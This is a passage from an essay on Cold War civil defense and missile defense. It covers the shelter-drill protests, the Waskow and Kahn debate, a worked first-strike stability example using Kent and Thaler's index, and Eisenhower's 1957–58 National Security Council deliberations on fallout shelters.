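The protesters objected mainly that civil defense was part of preparing for war, which they refused to take part in whether or not shelters worked. Muste noted that Eisenhower had ended his stay in hiding with a speech urging the public to support a bill on military reserves. When asked how they could oppose an effort to save lives, the protesters said they would help the victims of any attack, but not under military direction. Brown gives the example of British Quakers who refused to join civil defense preparations before the Second World War and then organized their own rescue and firefighting units during the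 bombing.

The protesters also argued that the drills were useless against a hydrogen bomb and served mainly to "condition the public to accept and expect war". Brown asserts that most people thought the drills provided a sound defense, but offers no direct evidence. The drill's imaginary bomb killed 2,991,280 New Yorkers and injured 1,776,899 more. Newspapers routinely printed such figures the next day, and a reader could easily have concluded from them that there was no defense.

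Later protests were much larger. The crowd in City Hall Park numbered 1,000 in 1960, according to Pace University, and almost 2,000 in 1961, including many mothers with small children, according to Marquette University's *Civil Defense Drill Protests* (2009). The government ended the drills in 1962. CONELRAD reports that the New York police had asked the government to end them, which suggests the protests had at least made the drills troublesome to run.

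### Three objections that do not fit together

McReynolds (1960), in *1960 Civil Defense*, urged readers of the Village Voice to join that year's protest. He called civil defense a deadly farce because it gave people a false sense of security in shelters that would not work. Some other critics said only that shelters would not work, while others said they would work well enough to tempt leaders into a war. People often made all three objections at once.

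Critics who say that shelters would not protect people, and also that they would protect people well enough for a president to risk war, must be thinking of two different wars. Fallout shelters might have been nearly useless in a full Soviet attack on American cities but quite useful against the few Soviet weapons that survived an American first strike. In that case, shelters would make war more tempting only to a government that was considering striking first.

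Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, combined several of these objections. In a passage that the Army survey reproduces, he called civil defense an illusion and said that it "encourages statesmen to take larger risks". Schwartz (1961), in *The Illusion of Civil Defence*, reviewed an earlier version of Piel's article for the Harvard student newspaper. Piel had written that a 50-megaton bomb would wreck buildings within about 13 miles but start fires up to 50 miles away. A bomb exploded high enough to do this would produce little fallout, so people might suffocate in shelters built to keep fallout out. Schwartz thought this a good but minor point, because officials were recommending fallout shelters for an attack on military bases, and Piel had mostly described an attack on cities.

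Waskow's pamphlet has a similar problem. He wanted to abolish civil defense because his stable deterrent requires people to remain exposed. But he also claimed that a nuclear war would leave no Americans alive a year later, with or without shelters. If so, shelters would not make people less exposed, and they could upset the deterrent only if somebody believed they worked.

He thought shelters would fail for several reasons. A shelter stocked for 300 people could not keep 400 alive, and the occupants might not be able to keep the extra people out. A daytime attack would come when most families were apart, and parents might open the shelter doors to look for their children. The Soviet Union could set some bombs to explode two weeks later, just as people were coming out. The biologist Bentley Glass had estimated that the soil could not produce safe food for five years after a 7,000-megaton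 attack.

These were serious problems, but they don't show that everyone would die. In the official studies that OTA later reviewed, even a very large attack left tens of millions of Americans alive after 30 days, though the estimates don't include later deaths from hunger and disease.

Waskow also thought shelters might increase the death toll, because the Soviet Union could respond with bigger bombs more cheaply than the United States could dig deeper. City shelters would give Soviet planners a reason to use bigger bombs if they wanted to kill as many civilians as possible, but not if they were aiming at missile bases, as the counterforce planners supposed.

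The critics' best argument is that people would trust in protection they did not have. The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Denounce Plans for Shelters* (November 1961) reported that four groups of professors across the country agreed that shelters created "a false sense of security" and so made war more likely. About 200 had signed a letter in the Boston area and almost as many in Cleveland. But the professors were predicting what other people would believe, and they were evidently not reassured themselves.

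At the 1965 panel, the physicist Eugene Wigner rejected the prediction that shelters would make the United States more provocative. He said that nuclear war would be catastrophic even with shelters, and that the United States "has no desire to extend its rule". The second reason doesn't answer the critics, who feared that the United States would take greater risks to defend places like West Berlin. It could do so without any desire for conquest, and Kahn had recommended civil defense partly so that the United States could take such risks.

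Leaders might also start to believe their own bluff. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1962) doubted that many people, even top policymakers, could keep thinking of civil defense as just a show to impress the Soviet Union. This is plausible, but a president also has military advisers and casualty estimates to correct a mistaken belief. The public had much less reliable information. Time reported in early 1962 that most knowledgeable sources thought the government's free booklet on shelters was far too optimistic. If shelters did cause overconfidence, it was probably more likely among voters than in the White House, and it would have led to risk-taking only if voters pushed their leaders into it.

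### Can a government make hostages of its own people?

Waskow's plan also faces a moral objection because it requires a government to deliberately leave its citizens exposed. Kahn (1984), in *Thinking about the Unthinkable in the 1980s*, argued that it was irresponsible and immoral to pursue deterrence regardless of the consequences without planning for its failure. Those left exposed would include children and people who had voted against the policy, and they could not opt out.

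Waskow could answer that forgoing shelters loses nothing if they are useless. But if shelters would save even a tenth of the victims, a government that chose not to build them would be accepting millions more deaths in a large war in order to make that war less likely.

Waskow could also appeal to consent. He wanted the president to explain the danger frankly and Congress to reexamine the whole policy. Democracies sometimes require citizens to risk their lives for the common good, as with conscription, and an informed public could reasonably choose to go without shelters if that reduced the chance of war enough to save more lives than shelters would. But nobody could measure that reduction, and parents who wanted a shelter for their children would be right to ask how the government knew it was large enough.

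Stopping those parents from building a shelter themselves would be even harder to justify. Waskow proposed only to end the government's program, although in principle private shelters would also weaken his deterrent if enough people built them. Banning them would have been awkward for him, because he opposed civil defense partly because he thought it would lead to government coercion.

Even willing hostages might not prevent every kind of attack. Wohlstetter quotes Kahn's view that most people value survival above revenge. A country that has lost everything may retaliate anyway, as Waskow assumed. But in Nitze's scenario of an attack that spares the cities, the president would have a reason not to fire back, because the public would be exposed. Waskow did not think any nuclear war would stay limited for long. He was probably right to doubt that governments could control one after losing their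 communications, but his deterrent depends on Soviet leaders sharing that doubt.

The pacifists in City Hall Park rejected the plan for a more basic reason. They opposed military violence for any purpose, including defense, and the plan would have left the United States threatening to kill millions of Soviet citizens.

### Kahn's reply

Kahn answered his critics in *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, a shorter book for general readers. In an extract from it, *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962), he complained that many of them objected to his studying nuclear war at all, and compared them to ancient kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news. Nuclear war might be immoral or insane, he wrote, "but it is not impossible", and people who refused to think about it would be less able to avoid it. He also argued that irrational leaders did not make analysis pointless, since an engineer can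 design a safety system for an asylum without assuming that the inmates are rational.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that not planning for war will prevent it, but not to Waskow, who had studied nuclear war in detail, down to the sanitation in the shelters, and concluded that one particular preparation would make it more likely.

Kahn also warned that people who assume the worst will neglect useful preparations because they think nothing can help, and may feel driven to give in to the enemy or start a preventive war. This warning does apply to Waskow, whose claim that no American would survive the first year allowed him to dismiss shelters without estimating how many lives they might save.

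But Kahn also accepted part of the critics' case. He wrote that the risks Americans were taking, and imposing on others, would depend strongly on their "preparations both intellectual and physical". He meant this as a reason to discuss nuclear war in public and prepare for it carefully, but it also implies that shelters could change the chance of war.

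## How a missile defense can reward whoever strikes first

According to the ragged-retaliation argument, which was aimed mainly at missile defense, a defense too weak to stop a full attack may still stop what the enemy has left after a first strike. This could be true even if nobody felt bolder or wanted a war, so the argument differs from Kahn and Waskow's dispute over whether shelters would make Americans bolder.

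A country that attacks first can send thousands of warheads at once, on a planned schedule, and overwhelm the defense. The victim's retaliation is smaller, because the attack has destroyed many of its missiles on the ground, and less coordinated, because the surviving crews may have lost contact with their capital and with one another.

The danger comes from each side's fear of the other. Schelling (1980), in a book first published in 1960, compared it to a gunfight in the Old West, where each man shoots because he thinks the other is about to shoot him in self-defense. If both were sure of living long enough to fire back accurately, neither would gain by shooting first. A partial missile defense weakens that assurance between countries, because it can block some of the missiles that a country has left to retaliate with after a first strike.

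### Origins of the argument

*Stability a Criterion for Evaluating Inspection and Control Systems*, a top-secret American paper by McRae and Sanison dated October 29, 1958, contains an early version of this argument. It examined whether inspections could prevent a surprise attack, a question that American delegates were preparing to discuss with the Soviet Union. McRae and Sanison doubted that they could, because either country could hide enough missiles to retaliate. Ten to twenty accurate missiles with ten-megaton warheads would do catastrophic damage, so hidden missiles would at least deter both sides. But if one side built even a "marginally effective" missile defense, they wrote, stability would disappear. That side could attack the missiles it knew about and use its interceptors against the few it had not found. The paper does not call this weakened response "ragged retaliation", and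 it is unclear who coined the phrase.

The problem would not arise if a country could build a complete defense. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, finished a Pentagon study of ways to limit damage from a Soviet attack, including interceptors, shelters and strikes on Soviet missiles. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalls that keeping 70 percent of Americans alive would have cost $28 billion. If the Soviet Union responded by adding missiles, the United States would have had to spend about two dollars for every Soviet dollar to stay at 70 percent, and probably six to stay at 90 percent. At those prices, any defense against a determined Soviet Union was likely to remain partial.

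Official American reports came to describe the country's vulnerability to Soviet retaliation as stabilizing, according to Payne (2021), a critic of the idea and a co-author of *Victory Is Possible*. On this view, missile defense and civil defense were both destabilizing. The dispute revived after President Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983. In 1984 the political scientist Charles Glaser argued in "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" that even highly effective defenses could leave the two countries less secure than mutual vulnerability did. Kent, who had retired from the Air Force and joined RAND, tried to measure the danger.

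### A worked example

Imagine two countries with 1,000 warheads each. Most of the warheads are in places that an attacker can hit, such as missile silos, bomber bases and ports, so a first strike leaves the victim only 200. Suppose also that *n* arriving warheads destroy this share of a society:

*D*(*n*) = 1 − exp(−*n*/100)

The first 100 warheads destroy 63 percent and the next 100 only another 23 percent, because the attacker aims at the most valuable targets first.

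With no defenses, a country that strikes first faces the other's 200 surviving warheads and loses 86% of its society. A country that waits faces all 1,000 and loses 100%, rounded to the nearest percent. Striking first therefore saves only 14% of the country's society, which gives it little incentive to start a nuclear war.

If each country then gets interceptors that can stop 150 warheads, the country that waits still faces 850 and loses 1.00, while the country that strikes first faces only 50 and loses 0.39. The interceptors raise the reward for striking first to 0.61 without making either country safer if the other attacks first.

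| Warheads each side can stop | Loss if it strikes first | Loss if it waits and the other strikes | Reward for striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 150 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 950 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The danger is greatest at intermediate levels of defense, and that range is wide. Once each side can stop 200 warheads, the attacker escapes unharmed, but the victim gets little benefit until its interceptors can stop most of a full attack. Two countries that start with no defenses and build steadily would be worse off for most of the buildup than they were at the start. The reward for striking first disappears only when each side can stop all 1,000 warheads.

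The danger also depends on how many warheads survive. If a first strike leaves the victim 600 warheads instead of 200, and each side can stop 150, the attacker still faces 450 and loses 0.99, so the reward for striking first is about 0.01. But the danger returns if both sides keep adding interceptors. Once each can stop 550, the attacker again faces only 50 warheads.

The example counts all 1,000 of the attacker's warheads against the victim's society, even though some of them must be used to destroy the victim's forces. This makes little difference if the 800 vulnerable warheads are mounted ten to a missile, as on the Soviet SS-18, because an attacker could aim two warheads at each of the 80 silos and have 840 left. But if every missile carried a single warhead, destroying 800 of them would take at least 800 warheads, leaving 200 for the cities. With defenses that stop 150, the victim would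 then lose 0.39, the same as the attacker, and there would be no advantage in striking first. Missiles with many warheads therefore made partial defenses more dangerous.

### Kent and Thaler's measure

Kent thought the usual way of judging deterrence was one-sided. It compared what Soviet leaders would suffer if they attacked with what they would suffer in peacetime. Since they would suffer nothing in peacetime, attacking always looked foolish. But in a crisis, they might compare attacking first with being attacked first. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, which Kent wrote with David Thaler in 1989, defines stability by whether either superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first.

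Kent's memoir, which RAND published, explains the arithmetic. The cost of a war to each side is the share of its own society that it loses, plus a smaller penalty for whatever it fails to destroy on the other side:

cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

If both countries lose 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The 0.3 is a judgment that leaders care much more about saving their own country than about destroying the other. Kent and Thaler then divided each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, and multiplied the two ratios:

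index = (U.S. cost of going first ÷ U.S. cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second)

The index is 1 when neither side gains by striking first and 0 when at least one side can escape all cost by doing so.

In the worked example without defenses, each country's cost is 0.86 if it strikes first and 1.04 if it strikes second, a ratio of about 0.83. Because both countries have the same ratio, the index is 0.69. When each side can stop 150 warheads, the index falls to 0.11. It is 0.97 if 600 warheads survive instead of 200, and 1 if both defenses can stop every warhead.

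The actual forces of the 1980s looked much safer than the example. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability in them, and concluded that the types of weapons and where each side kept them mattered more than the total number. Cutting the number could even reduce stability if it removed the weapons most likely to survive a first strike.

RAND reproduces a chart of the index at different levels of defense. In the middle is what Kent called a "sinkhole", where the United States could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 2,000 to 5,000. Kent once took an official of the Strategic Defense Initiative through the whole calculation. The official said "This is where we want to be" and pointed near the lowest part of the sinkhole.

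Kent and his colleague Randall DeValk concluded that two countries could, in principle, get safely through the middle stage of building defenses if both kept their forces hard to destroy. But the Soviet Union had more missiles suited to destroying silos, so the United States would have needed to build its defenses nearly twice as fast as the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders seem very unlikely to have agreed to that.

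Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, thought a very small defense might be able to stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without upsetting the balance between the superpowers. The first phase of the planned American system seemed to be larger than that.

Whether a missile defense counts as small depends on the other side's forces. In *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Glaser and Fetter (2001) estimated that China had about 20 single-warhead intercontinental missiles. A few dozen good interceptors would have made little difference against Russia's forces, but they might have stopped every missile China had left after an American first strike.

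Ellis (2025), in *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, rejects this reasoning. Ellis argues that the United States left itself open to Chinese missiles for decades, and that China still expanded its arsenal far more than the modest American defense could explain. Ellis also argues that a partial defense would make China less confident in nuclear threats. China's expansion is good evidence that American restraint does not guarantee Chinese restraint. But it does not change the arithmetic by which a missile defense can reward striking first, and a larger Chinese force would be one way to avoid that danger.

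### Submarines and bombers

Defenders of missile defense could reply that the victim of a first strike would have plenty of warheads left, because nobody could find its submarines. Schelling thought hidden submarines were so valuable that the United States should be glad if the Soviet ones were safe too. In his view, the Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect them, in case the Soviet Union found a way first, but Americans should perhaps hope that the search failed.

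Keeping more forces ready has a similar effect. Kent found that sending submarines to sea and preparing bombers for takeoff early in a crisis would raise the index, because more of them would survive. Even cheating on an arms treaty could raise it, since an attacker cannot target missiles it does not know about. But the index does not account for how the other side interprets such moves. A Soviet officer who saw American bombers lining up on their runways might conclude that the danger had grown.

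Putting warheads on submarines can protect them from a first strike, but they still have to get past the interceptors. In a RAND example with made-up but plausible numbers, the United States has 5,000 missile warheads, 3,000 of them on submarines that no one can attack. The Soviet Union has 7,000, and each side can intercept 3,800 warheads.

If the Soviet Union strikes first, it fires 5,000 warheads at American silos. The American defense stops 3,800, and the remaining 1,200 destroy all but 800 of the 2,000 warheads in the silos. The United States retaliates with those 800 and the 3,000 it has at sea, and the Soviet defense stops all 3,800. If the United States strikes first, the Soviet defense stops all 1,500 warheads that the United States aims at silos, and 3,200 Soviet warheads get through in reply. Kent and DeValk called the Soviet position "conditional survival" because the country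 survives only if it strikes first.

In this case, three thousand invulnerable warheads deter nothing because the Soviet Union can intercept them. But the case leaves out bombers. In mid-1983 American bombers carried about 2,900 weapons, which missile interceptors could not have stopped. Soviet bombers carried about 1,200, and the Soviet Union kept few of those bombers ready to fly. If both sides had built missile defenses, the United States would have depended on its bombers, and the Soviet Union would have had much less to fall back on.

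Real interceptors also perform worse than a number in a table suggests. The physicist Garwin, in *Theater Missile Defense, National IBM Systems, and the Future of Deterrence*, describes how an attacker can hide a warhead inside a balloon and release empty balloons around it, with heaters to imitate its warmth. Above the atmosphere, where balloons and warheads drift together, the defender may have to shoot at all of them. Cruise missiles can fly under the defense. If 200 surviving warheads arrive with a thousand good decoys, a defense that could stop 150 warheads in a test may stop very few, and the reward for striking first stays close to 0.14. This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it depends on missile defense not working.

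### Defending silos instead of cities

Interceptors that protect missile silos instead of cities make a first strike less rewarding, because more of the victim's missiles survive to retaliate.

In the worked example, suppose each country uses its 150 interceptors to guard 80 silos with ten warheads in each, and leaves its cities undefended. The attacker again sends 160 warheads, two for each silo. Only ten get through, so at least 70 silos survive. The victim has about 900 warheads left, and the attacker loses everything. To reduce the victim to 200 warheads, the attacker would have to send 310, and its loss would still be 0.86. At worst, then, defending silos leaves the reward for going first at 0.14, the same as with no defense.

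Silos are also easier to defend than cities. A city is ruined if one warhead in ten gets through, but a missile force can still retaliate if only part of it survives. Schelling observed that a defense with an even chance of saving Chicago would be discouraging, but one that saved a large fraction of the bombers and missiles might be more than enough. McRae and Sanison had made much the same point in 1958, calculating that if each missile base could shoot down three attackers on average, the enemy would need twice as many missiles, and some unstable situations would become stable. Garwin thought a 1960s proposal to guard Minuteman silos with adapted Hawk antiaircraft missiles would have worked for that limited purpose.

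The other side has to believe that the interceptors will only ever guard silos, which is difficult because radars and factories built to defend silos can also help defend cities. This was one of the issues when the Senate debated Safeguard in 1969. McRae and Sanison also foresaw that interceptors might become hard to tell from missiles meant for attack.

Their paper also complicates the usual view of shelters. They found that fallout shelters in the United States would make many unstable cases stable, because a Soviet attack on missile bases would no longer kill a large share of the people downwind. This follows from their assumption that an aggressor attacks only if it can do critical damage to the other society. Shelters would not deter an aggressor that only wanted to disarm its enemy.

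They did see one way shelters could help an attacker. A government cannot normally send its people to shelter without alerting the enemy, but it could do so under cover of a national air-raid drill. They therefore suggested that the two countries hold their drills at the same time.

### Would leaders trust an untested shield?

A president who ordered a first strike would be relying on interceptors that had never faced a real attack to protect the country. Glaser and Fetter argued that even a defense designed to stop a handful of missiles from a country like North Korea would not give American leaders much more freedom to act, because leaders could not be sure it would work and would still worry about their cities. The same doubts would matter far more in a war with the Soviet Union.

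Doubt about whether a defense will work reduces the reward for striking first but doesn't remove it. Suppose a president thinks the interceptors in the example are equally likely to stop 150 warheads or none. The expected loss from striking first is halfway between 0.39 and 0.86, or about 0.63, while waiting for the other side to strike still means losing 1.00. The reward for striking first is therefore 0.37, compared with 0.61 with a perfect defense and 0.14 with no defense.

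A cautious American planner is also likely to assume that American interceptors will fail, while a cautious Soviet planner is likely to assume that they will work. A missile defense could therefore frighten Soviet leaders without giving the American president any confidence in it. Soviet leaders would then feel pressure to strike early to forestall an attack that the United States was not considering.

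### Smaller losses are not tolerable losses

Losing 39 percent of American society in the early 1980s would have meant roughly 90 million deaths, if the figure refers to people. That is better than losing the whole society, but no sane leader would choose it over peace. The reward for striking first therefore matters only to a leader who already thinks the other side may be about to attack.

In Kent's approach, that leader's expected loss from waiting is the loss from going second multiplied by the chance that the other side attacks. In the example without defenses, striking first has the smaller expected loss only if that chance is above 86 percent. When each side can stop 150 warheads, the threshold drops to 39 percent. If 600 warheads survive a first strike, it goes back up to 99 percent.

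Defenses would therefore make no difference to a calm leader who put the chance of attack at 5 percent, and little to one already certain that war was coming. They would matter to a leader between these two, who feared an attack but might still have waited. Such a leader would be very frightened, and might not be calculating at all.

Kent accepted that stress, false information and misread intentions could also start a war, and did not think anyone could quantify them. He wanted to keep the weapons themselves from adding to the pressure. They could also add to it because each government would know that the other's threshold had fallen to 39 percent too, and would have to raise its estimate of the chance of attack.

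## Would shelters have made American leaders bolder? Eisenhower's decision of 1957 and 1958

In the winter of 1957–58 President Eisenhower and his senior advisers considered whether to build fallout shelters for the whole country. In secret meetings of the National Security Council, some of them argued directly about whether shelters would make the United States bolder. The government has since declassified nearly all of the note-takers' summaries of these discussions.

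### What the Gaither panel recommended

In April 1957 the Council asked a group of outside experts which ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack would do the most good for their cost. The group was officially named the Security Resources Panel (1957), but most people call it the Gaither panel after its first director, H. Rowan Gaither. More than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Council also asked the panel how well American retaliatory forces would deter an attack, and that became its main subject.

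The panel reported on November 7, about a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It gave the highest priority to protecting the Strategic Air Command's bombers, because a surprise attack when international tension was low might have destroyed most of them on the ground. It wanted perhaps 500 bombers able to take off within the available warning time, more bases to spread them over, strong shelters for the aircraft, and many more missiles. These measures would have cost $19 billion over five years. The panel gave "somewhat lower than highest value" to protecting civilians with better air defenses, missile defenses and a national system of fallout shelters.

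The fallout shelters alone would have cost about $25 billion, according to an appendix in the copy printed by the Joint Committee on Defense Production. In the panel's middle case, 2,500 megatons of Soviet weapons explode on American cities and military bases. Without protection, about half the population would be killed or injured, and fallout shelters would prevent nearly half of those casualties. Blast shelters costing another $20 to $30 billion might reduce casualties to about 10 percent of the population, but the panel wanted a year of research before anyone decided whether to build them.

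The panel also thought shelters would strengthen deterrence by helping to persuade Soviet leaders and American allies that the United States might use its bombers even if it was not attacked itself. Kahn later gave much the same reason. The panel was writing about what other governments would believe, not what a president would do, but those governments would probably not have kept believing that the United States was willing to do so unless this was partly true.

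Another appendix made an argument close to the critics'. It predicted that in the 1960s, once both countries had protected their missile and bomber bases, the victim's retaliation could still be decisive if the attacker had no fallout shelters. A country planning to strike first would therefore want shelters. Waskow built much of his pamphlet on this connection four years later, but nobody mentions it in the minutes of the Council's three main discussions.

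### First reactions in November 1957

Eisenhower heard a summary three days before the formal presentation. The White House's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that he thought shelters ranked "rather low in the list of priorities". He didn't oppose them, and he accepted that they would tend to deter a Soviet attack. But he did not see how the country could survive as an organized society if an attack destroyed half of its industries and cities.

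John McCloy, a banker who advised the panel, told Eisenhower that shelters would cost about $100 for each life they might save. The panel's figures work out to about $500 per life, since it expected a $25 billion program to save perhaps 50 million people. McCloy may have been thinking of the cost per person sheltered.

When the full Council met on November 7, Eisenhower asked John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, how American shelters would affect allies that had none. Dulles replied that the United States could "surely write off all of our European Allies", according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). He thought the United States would lose the alliance if it told Americans that they, but not the British or the French, must be saved from radiation. Dulles also feared that spending so much on weapons and shelters would leave too little for the economic side of the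 Cold War, and he thought an economic struggle was more likely than a nuclear war.

Eisenhower remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the panel's whole program, whatever it did to the people. He then took a smaller group to his office, where Robert Sprague, who had replaced Gaither as director, told them how few bombers could have taken off in time on a recent day when they were not on alert.

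### Hoegh and Dulles disagree about boldness

On January 16, 1958, Leo Hoegh, the head of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, argued for a $22.5 billion shelter program, with $750 million to be spent in the first year. According to the National Security Council minutes, he gave eight arguments. He said fallout shelters would reduce casualties by 35 to 45 percent and might save 50 million people, for about $125 each, the price of a year's car insurance. They would convince the Soviet Union that the United States could survive an attack and was therefore ready to retaliate. They would also be "a weapon for peace" because they would strengthen American diplomats at the conference table.

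Dulles, the secretary of state, questioned whether shelters would make diplomats bolder and concluded that they "would make us less bold". He agreed that the country would be better off with shelters if it could create them with a wave of the hand, but he worried about how Americans would react to building them. He thought people could not easily be in an offensive and a defensive mood at once, and that building shelters would weaken the offensive mood. A large program would also show that the government lacked faith in its ability to deter war. Many people in the cities would still be unprotected, and he expected that they might want peace at any price.

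This is the opposite of what critics like Waskow predicted, but it would not have comforted them much, because Dulles wanted the country to be bold. He thought Soviet leaders would stay out of a war only if they expected devastating retaliation. Someone who feared American recklessness could have used the same prediction to argue for building shelters.

Dulles offered no evidence for the prediction. It also depends on the shelters being only partly effective, since he expected the people left unprotected to want peace on any terms. And it covers only the public's mood while the country was building shelters, so a later president, with the shelters finished and a public used to them, might have felt differently.

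Dulles also sounded less worried about the public's nerves two months later. He told the Council that ordinary basements could save many people if families stocked them with food, water and medical supplies, and complained that nobody had told him what to keep in his own. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary, thought the government would have to terrify people before they would do this, but Dulles disagreed. It is not obvious why he expected federal shelters to frighten people so much more than stocking their basements would. He may have thought the difference was publicity, since he had said in January that he could accept a quiet program.

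George Allen, a former ambassador who directed the U.S. Information Agency, also rejected Hoegh's claim about diplomats. He said his own instinct as a diplomat would be to apologize for a vast shelter program. Europeans already thought Americans had a "war psychosis", and Allen suggested that the government publicly reject the shelter proposal.

### Would the Soviet Union strike before the shelters were finished?

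Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that shelters take time to build. If finished shelters would deter the Soviet Union, a big program might lead it to attack before the shelters were ready.

The panel had suggested building the shelters over about five years. It had also warned that from about 1959 until 1961 or 1962 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. If construction had kept to that schedule and the warning was right, much of the work would have happened when a Soviet attack had its best chance of success. But the United States would have been exposed in those years even without the shelter program. The program would only have given Soviet leaders reason to think that a later attack would accomplish less, or that the Americans would become harder to intimidate. This seems a weak reason to start a nuclear war, and it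 would have been weaker still if the United States had protected its bombers first, because a Soviet attack would then have brought full retaliation whether or not the shelters were finished.

Strauss gave such an attack as an example of how most arguments about shelters could be turned to support either side, not as a prediction. He asked for more information before the Council decided.

### Eisenhower's doubts about survival

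Hoegh's figures affected Eisenhower differently than Hoegh intended. Eisenhower took them to mean that shelters would prevent 50 million casualties, or 35 percent of the total. On that reading, more than 90 million Americans would still be dead or injured. He said this meant the complete destruction of the United States, and that nobody could talk about recovery after 100 million casualties.

Vice President Nixon made the same point with smaller numbers. He supposed that an attack would kill 40 million people with shelters and 60 million without them. The country would be finished either way, he said, so shelters would hardly change what Soviet leaders thought they could achieve. In March he repeated the argument with 30 and 50 million deaths, but conceded that the difference might matter to the 20 million people shelters would save.

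This reason for not building shelters is hard to defend. By Nixon's January figures, shelters would have saved a third of the victims, and nobody present suggested that they would raise the chance of war enough to outweigh that.

But the argument is useful evidence about whether shelters would have made leaders bolder. A leader who thinks that 40 million deaths would end the country has no more reason to risk war than one who expects 60 million. Eisenhower and Nixon thought this way even when they accepted Hoegh's estimates, so shelters offering this level of protection seem unlikely to have emboldened them. However, Eisenhower said that shelters might add to the country's chances if air defenses first reduced the damage to "manageable proportions". He doubted these particular shelters, and a much better system might have changed his mind.

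### What the Council refused and what it adopted

The Council decided in January not to start the kind of national program the panel had recommended. Civil defense policy had until then relied on evacuating cities. The Council did adopt the "concept" of fallout shelter as part of that policy, and it told a committee under Hoegh to propose practical steps.

The National Security Council discussed the committee's much smaller plan on March 27. According to its *Memorandum of Discussion at the 360th NSC Meeting* (1958), Treasury Secretary Robert Anderson feared that even building sample shelters around the country would create public pressure for a huge federal program. Eisenhower raised a similar problem. He had been told that a plain fallout shelter for 14 or 15 people on his farm would cost $25,000 to $30,000. He said he might be able to afford that if he found a good job after leaving office,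 but most of his neighbors could not. They would complain that only the rich were getting protection and insist that the government build shelters for everyone else.

The National Security Council's *Measures to Carry Out the Concept of Shelter* (1958), also known as NSC 5807/1, sets out what Eisenhower approved:

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Research on shelters and on how people would cope in them | $6.5 million a year |
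| A few small sample shelters, with trial stays by occupants | Up to $6 million in total |
| A sample survey of shelter space in existing buildings | $2 million |
| Public education about fallout and protection | Up to $12.5 million in the first year |
| Standby plans in case the government later wanted a faster program | $1.5 million a year |
| Fallout shelters in new federal civilian buildings | $6.5 million a year |

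Even if the government had spent all of this at once, the total would have been $35 million, less than a twentieth of what Hoegh had wanted for the first year. The new federal buildings would have provided about 125,000 shelter spaces a year. At that rate, sheltering the 200 million people in the panel's plans would have taken 1,600 years.

The Council put off a larger set of sample shelters, pilot projects in selected communities, and shelters in existing federal buildings and military construction. NSC 5807/1 made each property owner responsible for providing shelter on his own premises, with government information on how to do it. This did not address Eisenhower's worry that only the rich would be protected. By July, according to the National Security Council's *Briefing note for the 372d NSC meeting*, the civil defense agency's program for five of the approved measures had shrunk to about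 $11 million.

### Why recklessness hardly came up

The budget office had shown the Council in January that, with existing taxes, the government could pay for the panel's highest-priority measures over five years and still have a surplus. Adding shelters would turn the surplus into a $19 billion deficit, and adding the panel's contingency items as well would raise the deficit to $36 billion.

The Council's formal decision nevertheless called cost one consideration, "but not the determining" one. The chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers thought the country could afford shelters if it needed them, and Eisenhower said in March that money would not matter much if the government knew shelters would save millions of lives. Cost did matter indirectly, because a dollar spent on shelters could not go to bombers or air defenses. The Council gave those clear priority, and Nixon warned that public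 enthusiasm for shelters might divert money from them. Eisenhower also took the danger to the alliance seriously. People in Europe had told him that a large American shelter program would push their countries toward neutrality.

In January the Council decided that shelter measures must not create public overconfidence or a "passive defense psychology", or make the United States look preoccupied with preparing for war. Dulles remarked that the two superpowers might agree not to build shelters. But the minutes record nobody warning that shelters might tempt Eisenhower or a later president into a war.

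There are several possible reasons for this silence. The advisers may have thought that even with shelters, no president would gamble on a war that would kill tens of millions of people, which would be a reason to doubt that shelters would embolden leaders. They may also have been reluctant to suggest in front of Eisenhower that a president could become reckless. Some of them would have welcomed a bolder country. Hoegh offered greater firmness as a benefit of shelters, and Dulles opposed them partly because he expected them to weaken the country's firmness. Fear of recklessness was therefore not an open reason for the refusal, but it may still have been justified.

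The minutes are also staff summaries, drafted after the meetings, and two lines of the January discussion of Soviet shelters are still classified. At the March meeting Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, summed up the consensus as favoring research, surveys, pilot studies, public education and standby plans, and opposing the rest. Then Abbott Washburn, the acting director of the U.S. Information Agency, argued for at least a few sample shelters, and Eisenhower called the question one of the hardest in the world to decide wisely. Cutler offered to settle the final wording with him privately. The minutes don't record why the final version included sample shelters and shelters in new federal buildings but left out the pilot studies.

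They also record predictions by people who had never governed a country with effective shelters, some of them officials whose departments stood to gain or lose money. Dulles had another reason to doubt that shelters would make leaders bolder. He didn't think mutual vulnerability had made them timid. At a March 20 meeting recorded by the National Security Council (1958), Cutler worried that allies no longer trusted the United States to use nuclear weapons in their defense. Dulles answered that it would of course use them if the allies' vital interests were threatened, and asked what was wrong with mutual deterrence. If he meant it, shelters could have added little to his resolve, but he may not have, since a secretary of state could hardly have said anything else without weakening the threat.

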